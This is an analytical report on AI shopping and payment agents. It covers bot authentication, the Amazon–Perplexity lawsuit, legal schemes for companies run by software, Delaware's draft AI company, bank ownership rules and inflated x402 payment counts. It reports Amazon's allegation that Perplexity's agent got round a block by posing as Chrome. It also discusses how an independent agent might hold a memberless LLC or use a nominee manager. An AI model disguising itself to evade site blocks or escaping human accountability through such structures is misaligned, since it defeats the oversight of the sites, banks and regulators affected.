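A site has to recognise agents before it can either welcome or refuse them. Browsers have long identified themselves in the *user-agent string*, a line of text sent with each request. The string doesn't prove which program sent the request, because any program can send any text.

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets a program sign parts of a web request, and a draft called Web Bot Auth applies the method to bots and agents. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key at its web address. The agent uses the matching private key to sign the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, and the site fetches the public key to check the signature. Someone who copies the request cannot use it at another site or after it expires.

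The site can then verify that whoever holds the company's key signed this request recently. If it recognizes the company, it can apply rules to that company's agents and complain to the company when they misbehave. But if the company signs for a million customers with one key, the signature does not identify which customer the agent is acting for. It also does not show that the customer wanted this action, or rule out prompt injection. An independent agent with no person or company behind it could also generate a key and sign its requests correctly.

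Agent registries are meant to attach more information to the key. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) compares several. The Agent Name Service works like the internet's directory of domain names, while ERC-8004, a blockchain proposal, has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. Goenka and colleagues conclude that agents' claims about their abilities are often self-declared, and that current systems cannot trace authority from a human through an agent to the tools it calls. They are promoting their own registry, which gives them a reason to find fault with the others. But they are probably right about tracing authority, because an agent can control a registered key without having permission to act for someone. A site that needs information about the person has to request something else, such as a login the user has approved or a signed mandate of the kind AP2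 uses.

An agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Smith considered this problem central to the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, because Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have identified the Assistant and let Amazon block it.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity were in dispute before Comet existed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote that Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own in November 2024, and stopped when Amazon objected. In August 2025 Amazon detected Comet's agent in its store and blocked it. Kaba wrote that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block, and that Comet was passing itself off as Google Chrome. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string that identifies Comet to avoid the block.

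Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The appeals court suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August.

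The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The federal statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith read "whoever" as a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity is a legal person, but its servers never contacted Amazon's. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's machine and sent instructions back to it, and Smith held that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The only remaining candidate was the user, who had an account and was allowed in. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make Amazon's customers accomplices to a crime.

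In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) overstates the ruling by writing that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, and Smith limited it to the facts before the court, in which the browser ran on the customer's own computer. An agent that opens Amazon's pages from its developer's data centre would present different facts. The court also expressly left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

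Amazon has since turned to those terms. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that, it may also reopen the hacking claim, because Smith did not rule out reaching a different conclusion if the record changed.

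The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Muse users saw a notice saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

### The sellers' reasons and the agent makers' replies

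Amazon's stated objections concern honesty, security and shopping quality. It wants agents to identify themselves and respect a seller's decision not to take part, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. It argues that agents handling passwords put customers at risk, particularly if those agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. Kaba added that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method and does not offer to add a new item to a delivery the customer has already arranged.

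Perplexity replied that login details stay on the user's device and that easier shopping brings sellers more sales, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity regards its agent as the customer's own assistant, and so quite different from a bot that copies websites in bulk. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert cited involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Meta says that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it.

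Perplexity also says that Amazon's real aim is to protect its advertising and its sales of extras. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, likewise expects retailers that sell their shoppers' attention to resist agents. This explanation is hard to separate from Amazon's own complaint that agents bypass its personalised pages, because those pages also let Amazon show people things they did not come to buy. Amazon does not object to shopping agents as such, since it has its own, Buy For Me, which lets customers buy from other brands without leaving Amazon's app.

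Shopify, which supplies software to shops and earns more when they sell more, welcomed Muse. If this split holds, access will depend largely on how each seller makes its money, and better security or identification will lead only some of the sellers that now refuse agents to accept them.

### The stage this layer has reached

Some providers' interfaces are *permitted* for delegated agents, while other providers refuse them. Cloudflare lets an agent open an account for its user, but Amazon has refused both Comet and Muse. Cloudflare's route does not count as *working* because a person must still accept its terms. Sellers that accept x402 payments instead of requiring an account have reached the *working* stage.

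Much of MCP's growth probably comes from agents using accounts that people have already opened and connected, so it is weaker evidence of progress toward the *common* stage than its size suggests. That stage requires agents to open a tenth of new business accounts themselves. Nobody publishes that share, but it is probably close to zero, since one of the providers most open to agents still requires a human click.

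Independent agents can buy from x402 sellers and use any MCP server that requires no login. Elsewhere they would have to pass as a person or as somebody's assistant. The Amazon ruling gives little guidance about independent agents because it treats the user as the one who enters the site, and these agents have no user.

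## Whether an agent can hold a company or a bank account: legal texts and first cases

A company can own what it buys and sue a seller, so an agent that controls one does not need to be a legal person itself. In the United States, obtaining a company looks easier than opening a bank account for it.

### How an LLC could lose its last human

The law professor Shawn Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps for handing an LLC over to software:

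1. A human founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the document that sets its internal rules, under which the company acts as a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the program needs.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The second step matters most. It relies on the principle that an operating agreement can adopt the output of any physical system as the company's own acts, which Bayern, Burri and colleagues call the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. For example, an agreement might provide that the company accepts a contract whenever the program signs it with a certain key. A court could then check the signature to find out what the company had decided, without asking whether the program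 was intelligent. One of the paper's examples is a file-storage service that takes customers' payments, rents space from firms such as Amazon and has nobody in charge.

Such a company would still have to obey the law. It could be sued, and if nobody answered, it would lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could retain a lawyer before leaving, whose only power would be to defend the company.

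Critics have attacked the second and fourth steps. An agreement to do whatever a program decides may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary.

The fourth step is more doubtful, because LLC statutes generally require a company with no members to dissolve. The uniform act many states have used as a model allows 90 days. New York allows 180 days, or any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". On Bayern's reading, a founder could presumably set that period at a thousand years. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, thinks courts would reject this because it defeats the purpose of the statute. The New York clause does seem intended more to give heirs time to find a new member than to let the company continue without one.

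Bayern answers that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole too, and courts came to accept it. The comparison only partly supports Bayern's argument, because a one-person company still has a person whom a judge can question or order to act.

German lawyers have argued about memberless companies since 1915. A German limited company can lose its only member accidentally, for instance by inheriting its own shares. Some scholars thought a company without members could continue indefinitely, while others thought any act that left it without members was void. According to Bayern, Burri and colleagues, the prevailing view is that such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. British law has a more direct obstacle to companies run entirely by software, because every company there needs at least one human director.

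### Two LLCs that own each other

Bayern has a second design for states that require an LLC to have a member. The founder creates two LLCs whose operating agreements require them to follow the program's decisions. Each LLC then admits the other as a member, and the founder withdraws from both. Each is now the other's only member, so neither has a human member.

Delaware's corporation statute addresses a similar problem by barring a corporation, and any subsidiary it controls, from voting the corporation's own shares. Directors could otherwise use those votes to entrench themselves. LLC statutes usually have no equivalent. Bayern adds that such a rule would make no difference here, since the program can stay in control without either LLC voting.

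A founder could also keep human members but leave them with little practical control. Suppose the operating agreement puts the program in charge and requires the written consent of all 40 members to change anything. Together the members could take back control, but a single member who had moved away or lost interest would be enough to prevent it. Bayern points out that ordinary LLCs often end up deadlocked in this way, and courts would have trouble telling which deadlocks were deliberate.

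One state with favourable law would probably be enough, because American courts normally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. Bayern also argues that a founder who ignored the rules would be hard to detect, and reads Scherer as accepting that the technique would work in practice.

No court seems to have ruled on either design, and the two sides are partly answering different questions. Bayern argues persuasively that nobody would stop such a company from forming, because a state filing office does not investigate who will make its decisions. Scherer's objection matters later, when a creditor or an attorney general asks a judge to dissolve the company. A memberless LLC that paid its bills and attracted no lawsuits might last for years, but a supplier considering a large contract with it would have to allow for the chance that it had already dissolved. American company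 law has therefore reached the *permitted* stage for independent agents on Bayern's reading but not on Scherer's.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted that Bayern's technique works and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that companies with no human controller would do best in crime and terrorism. Managers' fear of prison helps restrain a human-run company, but a program has no such fear. The program could also use the company's identity to trade and build up wealth while customers assumed that people were running the business. Bayern quotes LoPucki's conclusion that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the technique.

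LoPucki thought governments would find algorithmic companies hard to stop. Governments do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration if one government restricts or bans it. States and countries that earn fees from companies also have a reason to stay lenient.

The claim that governments don't know who controls a company almost became outdated in the United States. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most American companies to report their *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the US Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. The argument about crime has less support. LoPucki reasoned from incentives and had no actual algorithmic company to examine, and a program can often commit fraud with a stolen identity instead of a company.

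### Blockchain company laws and bans on AI personhood

Several states already provide for software in their company law, but they wrote those provisions for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) rather than for autonomous agents. A DAO is a group that holds money and makes decisions through blockchain programs called smart contracts, usually by letting token holders vote. If a DAO has no legal form, its participants risk personal liability for its debts.

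Wyoming passed the first American statute for DAOs in 2021. It treats a DAO as a type of LLC and originally let founders choose between management by the members and management by an algorithm. Tennessee followed in 2022 with a similar choice between members and smart contracts. Utah's law, which took effect in 2024, gives DAOs their own company form.

An agent might be able to run a DAO organized as an LLC if the company's smart contract obeyed any instruction signed with the agent's key. Wyoming also allows a DAO to be dissolved if it takes no action for a year, but an active agent could easily avoid this. Ordinary LLC rules apply to anything Wyoming's DAO statute does not cover, so a DAO whose last member left would face the same dispute as other LLCs over whether it must dissolve. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) notes that Delaware's proposal, unlike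 the blockchain laws, specifically allows AI agents to be managers.

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, each with similar language about animals or the natural environment. Utah's law forbids its government to recognise AI as a person, but the state also recognises companies governed by software. The two laws are compatible because in Bayern's design the legal person is the LLC, and the program only determines what the LLC does. To prevent such an arrangement, a ban would have to cover control as well as personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do so by barring AI systems from serving as a company's directors, officers or managers.

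### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware has gone furthest towards a company designed for an agent, though so far it has only plans. A joint resolution in July 2025 started the work. The Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) said the plan would need legislation, and by the end of that year a subcommittee of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) was working towards a draft.

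The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AIC could operate only in a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial that may exempt a business from some rules. An AI agent would manage the AIC "without routine human supervision or intervention". The company could own property, make contracts and pursue any lawful business except banking.

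#### The responsible member

Every AIC must have exactly one member, who chooses the agent. If the agent stops working, the member has to run the business until a replacement takes over, which must happen within 30 days. The definition of a member includes individuals, but the sandbox accepts applications only from Delaware entities, so an individual would first have to form an ordinary company.

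The draft blocks both of Bayern's designs for AICs. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot override this. One AIC also cannot be the member of another. But the member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and the draft does not require a human to own that LLC. In theory, an AIC's member could therefore be one of two LLCs that own each other. The admission committee would first have to approve the application, which asks for a named individual as a point of contact and for the legal history of the applicant's key personnel.

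#### Capital and liability

The member must provide enough cash or near-cash securities for the company's business. Delaware's Secretary of State would set a minimum. If the minimum were $50,000 and an AIC owed $30,000, its total assets would have to exceed $80,000, including at least $50,000 in cash or short-term securities. It would also have to be able to pay its debts as they came due.

In return, the member is generally not liable for what the AIC does, unless the member used it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it do business the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. A member who failed to keep the AIC adequately capitalised would also lose part of the protection.

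It is not clear how much the member's liability shield would cover after a large loss. If a mistake by the agent left the AIC owing $2 million, the member's duty to keep it adequately capitalised would seem to require the member to pay in about that much, and creditors could enforce the duty. But under another clause, the member does not owe the company's debts even "by way of contribution". As the text stands, a court would have to decide which clause prevails. The drafters probably meant the shield to prevail, since the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told the local news site Spotlight Delaware that the shield was the incentive to take part.

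#### Records, knowledge and lawsuits

The agent must document every action in a signed record. The member and the state can inspect the AIC's records, and the member must keep them for at least two years after the trial.

Many legal claims depend on what someone knew or intended, which is awkward when a program makes the decisions. Under the draft, a court would presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. It would also presume that the agent and the company knew every fact the agent holds or could derive from its training. For a language model trained on much of the internet, that could be an enormous number of facts, and an AIC might spend much of its time in court trying to rebut this presumption.

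The agent has less power in court than supporters have suggested. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says the company could sue "at the agent's direction", but under the draft only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights.

#### Getting in, and getting out

A committee would decide which applicants to admit. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, as well as lawyers and AI specialists. It would normally have 30 days to decide, and a rejected applicant could not appeal. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but the agency responsible for a rule could veto the exemption. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut the agent down.

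Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose who its member is, that the trial is temporary and that Delaware does not endorse it. Read literally, the draft also bars AICs from selling to the general public. A trial may involve only "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. If Luna, Andon Labs' shop agent, operated as an AIC, it could buy stock from wholesalers but could not sell to walk-in customers.

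Each trial could last up to 24 months, and the whole sandbox could last up to 30. If Delaware enacted the bill at the end of June 2027, the sandbox would have to open by the end of December 2027 and would close by the end of June 2030. The legislature could then make the AIC permanent, change it or let it lapse.

### The argument over the draft

Nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature by 19 November 2026, when Quinn said it was still a draft. Spotlight Delaware expects its introduction in 2027. To pass, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber, because it imposes a tax on AICs.

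Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind the framework. They argue that agents will do business regardless of the law, and that a legal form gives injured parties something to sue and investigators a trail to follow. If the United States offers no such form, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

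The point about records is a good one, because an ordinary LLC that uses an agent already gives an injured party someone to sue, but it doesn't have to log each of the agent's actions or hold a minimum amount of cash. The offshore argument is weaker. Because the sandbox is voluntary and requires applicants to identify themselves, it would attract firms that were willing to be supervised anyway, and people who wanted an untraceable agent would not apply.

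Patrick Callahan, the subcommittee's chair, argued that agents were already transacting with no clear party accountable for mistakes. His example was Morgan Stanley, which he said was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. The example is a poor one, because a large bank has to know whose account each trade belongs to.

The main objection is to the AIC's liability shield, which Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called excessively generous, with an underdeveloped justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Every LLC shields its owners to some extent. The AIC also rules out certain arguments that creditors use to hold an owner liable, such as that the company was merely the owner's instrument, so long as the company had adequate capital at the time. How generous this is depends largely on the minimum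 capital required, which nobody has published. If the minimum were $10,000, a supplier that lost $500,000 through an agent's mistake might recover very little. A minimum of $1 million would protect the supplier but keep out most small firms.

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents about safety assessments and industry's role. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The House committee's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, also complained of a lack of transparency. The draft partly supports that complaint, since it exempts the records that participants submit from Delaware's public-records law. The committee running the sandbox would have to publish a final report, but interim reports would be optional.

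Delaware also has a financial motive. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of company would be a huge benefit. The sandbox would add little, since 100 AICs paying the proposed $1,000 annual tax would bring in $100,000. The larger gain would come from a permanent form that companies from elsewhere choose to use. LoPucki expected this competition for fees to make states lenient.

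Even if the bill passed unchanged, it would do little for independent agents. It would recognise a delegated agent as a company's manager, with an identifiable member behind it, and would shut the company down if that member disappeared.

### Why the bank account is harder than the company

To form an LLC, someone files a short form with a state and pays a fee. The state checks that the form is complete and the name is available. It usually does not ask who will own the company or make its decisions. A bank has to ask about both, and can face large penalties if it does not.

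An American company normally needs a tax number before it can open a bank account. To get the number, it must name a "responsible party", who must be a human being unless the applicant is a government body. The bank then runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks on the company itself.

Since 2018, a federal rule has required banks to identify two kinds of beneficial owner when a company becomes a customer: each individual who owns at least 25 percent of it, and one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing it. The company must always have an individual of the second kind, even if nobody meets the ownership threshold, for example because five people own 20 percent each.

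Bayern's companies fail here. A memberless LLC has no owners to list, which the rule allows, but it also has no individual in control. The pair of LLCs also fails, because A and B own each other and the bank needs to identify a human. The arrangement may still satisfy an LLC statute that requires a member.

An agent could hire someone to be named on the form as the company's manager. If that person had real authority over the company, the agent would no longer be independent. If the person only lent a name, the form would be false, and both the company and the person could be committing a crime. Human criminals have long used this technique, so banks already look for accounts whose official manager seems to know little about the business.

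Moving to another jurisdiction also helps less with bank accounts than with company law. One lenient state may be enough to form the LLC, but the federal ownership rule covers banks in every state. The European Union has a similar rule, which requires a bank that cannot find an owner above the threshold to identify a senior manager instead. An agent could still look for a careless bank, but the bank can close the account as soon as it notices.

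A Delaware AIC could open a bank account more easily because its member can be traced to identifiable people. It would be less clear whom to name as the person in control, since under the draft statute an AI agent manages the business. A bank could probably name an officer of the member, because the member appoints the agent and can dissolve the company. The draft does not settle this or require any bank to accept an AIC as a customer.

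The AIC would probably need one that did. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, and Meyer replied "On it!" But the draft's capital test counts money, bank balances and short-term securities. Stablecoins do not clearly fall into any of these categories, so an AIC that holds only stablecoins could fail the test, however many it holds.

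Outside Delaware's scheme, a company can avoid banks as long as its suppliers and customers accept stablecoins, which it can hold in a wallet that doesn't require a beneficial owner. It would find it harder to pay rent, wages and taxes, because most recipients still expect ordinary dollars.

### Manfred and Meow

Two early ventures involve agents in setting up companies: ClawBank's Manfred, from May 2026, and a company-formation service from Meow, a business-banking platform. The legally important fact in any such case is whose name is on the documents, which a headline about an AI starting a business may not show.

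An agent can do much of the work of forming a company, including picking an available name, drafting the operating agreement, filling in the state's form and paying the fee. Formation agencies have done the same for human clients for decades, and nobody would have said that they owned the companies. The tax number and the bank account are a better test of whether an agent can hold a company, because both require an individual. If Manfred or a Meow customer's agent obtains a US company with both, and the forms are truthful, then a person is responsible for the tax application and the bank regards a person as having control. The agent is therefore a delegated one, even if it completed all the paperwork.

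That would still be useful progress for delegated agents. If founders need five minutes to confirm their identity instead of a week to do the paperwork, they will form more companies and may let agents run them. But this kind of account opening is not yet native, because it requires an identity check. A clear first case for an independent agent would need a company with no human member or manager, property in the company's name, and a court willing to hear a claim against the company.

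## How much agents pay today: blockchain records, checkout data and surveys

An agent without a bank account can already pay through x402. These payments settle on public blockchains, where anyone can count them, and by mid-2026 several trackers had counted well over 100 million. But most were between wallets that seem to be linked, so the totals are poor evidence of how many agents buy things. Shopping agents leave no comparable public record, because their orders pass through shops, card networks and AI companies, which publish only the figures they choose to.

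### How Ling and colleagues counted x402 payments

The most careful count comes from Ling and colleagues, who are university researchers. They found 136.7 million x402 settlements, worth $44.1 million in total, on Coinbase's blockchain, Base, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

The blockchain doesn't label payments as x402, because the web request that prompts each payment happens elsewhere. It shows only a transfer of the stablecoin USDC that the payer signed and someone else submitted, and other businesses use the same kind of transfer. All such transfers on Base during the period totaled $772 million. The addresses that submitted them also handled other crypto business, and their USDC transfers of every kind totaled $42.3 billion. Ling and colleagues therefore counted a transfer only if it was of this kind and a known x402 facilitator had submitted it. They took their list of 30 facilitators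 from two separately maintained directories, which agreed on 29 of them.

Ling and colleagues then had to work out which payments were between separate parties. Investigators of fake trading usually look for identical amounts, constant activity and wallets with a common source of funds. These signs are much less useful here, since a real agent may pay the same tenth of a cent all night, and a company may fund hundreds of customers' agents from one account. They instead checked whether the money reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it. They grouped wallets that had the same dedicated funder or shared an improbable pattern in their addresses, and sorted the settlements into three categories.

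| Category | What puts a settlement there | Share of settlements | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious** | A wallet pays itself, or the money circulates in a group that it never leaves | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| **Internal** | Payer and recipient are in the same linked group, but some money leaves the group | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| **Unattributed** | The recipient is outside the payer's group, or the payer is in no known group | 15.02% | 29.09% |

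Most of the fictitious settlements came from three wallets, which paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. Copper's *Opening Bell* (2026), a newsletter from a crypto custody firm, also attributed a large part of the totals on public trackers to that month's self-payments.

The largest internal group belonged to a service called lnpay. Its operator gave each of 337 wallets $40 or $50, and they made 31.6 million payments to a wallet that the operator also controlled. That wallet took in $415,765 and returned 98 percent of it to the original funder.

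Internal payments may record real usage, for example when a company holds wallets for its customers' agents. But such payments would resemble entries in the company's own ledger, and would not show that separate buyers and sellers had adopted x402.

### From $187,861 to $20.3 million

Ling and colleagues put an upper bound of $20.3 million on independent demand but do not give a single estimate. They calculate the upper bound by subtracting only the fictitious payments. Subtracting the internal payments as well would leave $12.8 million.

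The lower bound is $187,861, the part of the unattributed money that went to sellers listed in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services. The catalogue's 25,163 listings for Base lead to only 811 different recipients, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. When the researchers sent a request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, only about half replied with a demand for payment.

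The true figure could be well above $187,861, because a service can accept x402 payments without joining the catalogue. It could also be lower, because a seller could have paid itself and concealed the link. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that finding no link between a payer and a seller does not prove they are unrelated.

Ling and colleagues also tried to judge the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 wallets, and models trained on the clear cases classed 88 percent of the unattributed payers as resembling manufactured traffic. The researchers sensibly kept this result out of their bounds, because the labellers may have been wrong about how a real agent behaves.

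Neither bound measures spending by agents. Any script can make an x402 payment, and the blockchain does not record whether a language model chose the purchase or whether the seller delivered anything. The data also do not distinguish delegated agents from independent ones.

Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to estimate the agents' share for TRM Labs, a blockchain-analysis company. Hodge started with $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Hodge then counted a wallet as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. Under a stricter test, this pattern also had to last for months, and the wallet had to either appear in a public agent registry or have paid more than one seller.

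Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the remaining money passed these tests, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million over roughly 16 months. Hodge admits that the requirement for varied prices is questionable. An agent that bought port data for one cent every morning would fail both tests, and a simple script that paid varying prices could pass the looser one.

### Why a large count costs so little

An operator that pays its own wallets gets nearly all its money back. The facilitator usually pays for gas. lnpay's 31.6 million payments cost a net $6,917 after the funder recovered its money.

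Ling and colleagues estimated that reproducing the whole count would cost $355,583 in gas. They multiplied the average gas used in 39 sampled transactions by the number of settlements and the price of gas. The estimate is rough, with a range of $96,000 to $554,000, and a larger sample of 612 transactions gave $142,996. Any of these amounts would be a small marketing budget for a technology company, and the facilitators would pay it.

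Operators also have a reason to inflate the count, because public indexes rank x402 services by number of payments and the promoters of some crypto tokens cite payment volumes. When Coinbase's facilitator, the largest on Base, began charging for each settlement on 1 January 2026, daily settlements had their largest sustained fall of the period. Several groups of wallets shut down around the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall the fee caused.

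The number of payers is harder to reconcile with real growth, because it should have risen if more people had been trying x402. Between October and December 2025, active payers fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average number of payments each made in a month rose from 23 to 920.

### Why other trackers give different totals

Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days. The x402 project's website gave $24 million, the data company Allium found about $3 million on the blockchain, and a filter built by another data company, Artemis, reduced this to $1.6 million. Levine is a partner at the crypto arm of a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in agent payments, which makes the low figure more credible.

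Artemis also supplied the data for a study with Visa. It found that x402 had carried 109.6 million payments worth $15.0 million by 21 April 2026, excluding identified wash trading and tests. The count probably includes most of the payments that Ling and colleagues call internal, because they found only 20.5 million unattributed payments on Base. Visa's summary gives the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply about 14 cents. The study also found that MPP had settled about $25,000 across 115,000 payments in its first few weeks.

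Three months later, Artemis's adjusted total for agent payments had risen to $59.8 million, according to Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026). Most of the increase came from the Polygon blockchain, where recorded volume rose from zero in May to $29.0 million in July. Polygon was refunding facilitators' fees at the time. The number of payments also barely changed from day to day, which Sandmark thought looked more like one large automated process than thousands of separate users.

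Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives further reason to doubt Polygon's growth. In August, 5.7 million of Polygon's 8.1 million payments of this type were for exactly one cent and moved between a few hundred wallets. A single contract belonging to a trading venue received 64 percent of the money.

The $2.6 billion in Bitquery's title includes every signed transfer of the kind x402 uses, across five blockchains, whether or not a known facilitator submitted it. One service for moving money between blockchains accounted for 88 percent of the total.

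Merit Systems' *State of Agentic Commerce* (2026) counted 13.5 million x402 payments in the 30 days to 1 July and concluded that growth was still accelerating. It counted another 503,632 payments through MPP. Ling and colleagues traced the June increase in x402 payments on Base to one payer and one recipient, who began on 9 June and added about 395,000 settlements a day. At that rate, this pair would account for about 8.7 million of Merit's 13.5 million. The newsletter Own Your Mind (2026) found that in the 30 days to 4 July, settlements rose 405 percent, while their value fell 21 percent and the number of payers fell 36 percent.

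*Open Agentic Commerce* (2026) gives Merit's running totals as $52.1 million for x402 and $214,300 for MPP. MPP totals can miss card payments, which aren't recorded on a blockchain. Dune's *Agentic Payments* dataset, for example, covers only MPP payments on Tempo's blockchain.

Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, published by the crypto trading firm Keyrock, reported over $73 million across 176 million payments, a higher total than Merit's from fewer payments. The average payment was 41 cents, compared with 27 cents in Merit's running total, so Keyrock may have included some large transfers that Merit left out.

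| Count | Payments | Value before filtering | Value after filtering | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, to June 2026, Base only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.19–20.3 million | University researchers |
| Visa and Artemis, to April 2026 | 109.6 million after filtering | – | $15.0 million | Visa paid for the study, helped design MPP and sells agent payment services |
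| Merit Systems, mid-2026 | 191.5 million | $52.1 million | – | Sells products for agent payments |
| Keyrock (Harvey) | 176 million | $73 million | – | Worked with Coinbase and Tempo, which created x402 and co-created MPP |
| TRM Labs (Hodge), to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million | Sells blockchain monitoring |

Those who profit from agent payments tend to publish unfiltered totals. The analysis companies have the opposite incentive, since customers are more likely to pay for expert help if the raw records are misleading. But Ling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a published method, so the doubts about the headline numbers probably don't depend on the analysis companies' commercial interests.

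Later figures need the same caution. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported that the analysis company Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, close to Ling and colleagues' count before filtering. Chainalysis also found that about 90 percent of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days. It took this as a sign that developers were funding continuing work, but an operator circulating its own money would also have to keep refilling its wallets.

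Some of the trade is clearly real. Levine describes a web-scraping service that charges one cent per query and a service that sells business contact data to sales teams' agents. Bitquery found about 1,300 sellers on Base that had received at least ten payments in July. Roughly three-quarters of them were still trading in August, as were more than 90 percent of those with at least 100 payments. These regular sellers are better evidence of a market than the payment totals, although Bitquery's method also counts some sales unrelated to x402.

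### Shoppers use AI to choose, then pay themselves

Most figures about AI shopping measure recommendations. A chatbot might find a pair of trainers and send the shopper to the shop's website to pay, which requires no change to the payment system. Surveys and traffic counts often count these referrals together with purchases that agents make.

EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) reported that 69 percent of US consumers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping, most commonly to find deals, compare prices and summarise promotions. On Cyber Monday, AI traffic to US retail sites was 91 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) cited Salesforce's finding that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping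 with AI.

*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents' share of Black Friday orders at about one in 6,150, or 0.016 percent. If each shopper placed one order, more than 3,000 shoppers used AI for every order that an agent placed.

Even this small share may represent more money than x402 carries, because one pair of trainers costs as much as thousands of API calls. If agents had placed one in 6,150 of Cyber Monday's orders, and those orders were of average size, they would have spent about $2.5 million that day. The upper bound for x402 on Base is about $72,000 a day. The usual difference must be smaller, since Cyber Monday is the busiest shopping day of the year.

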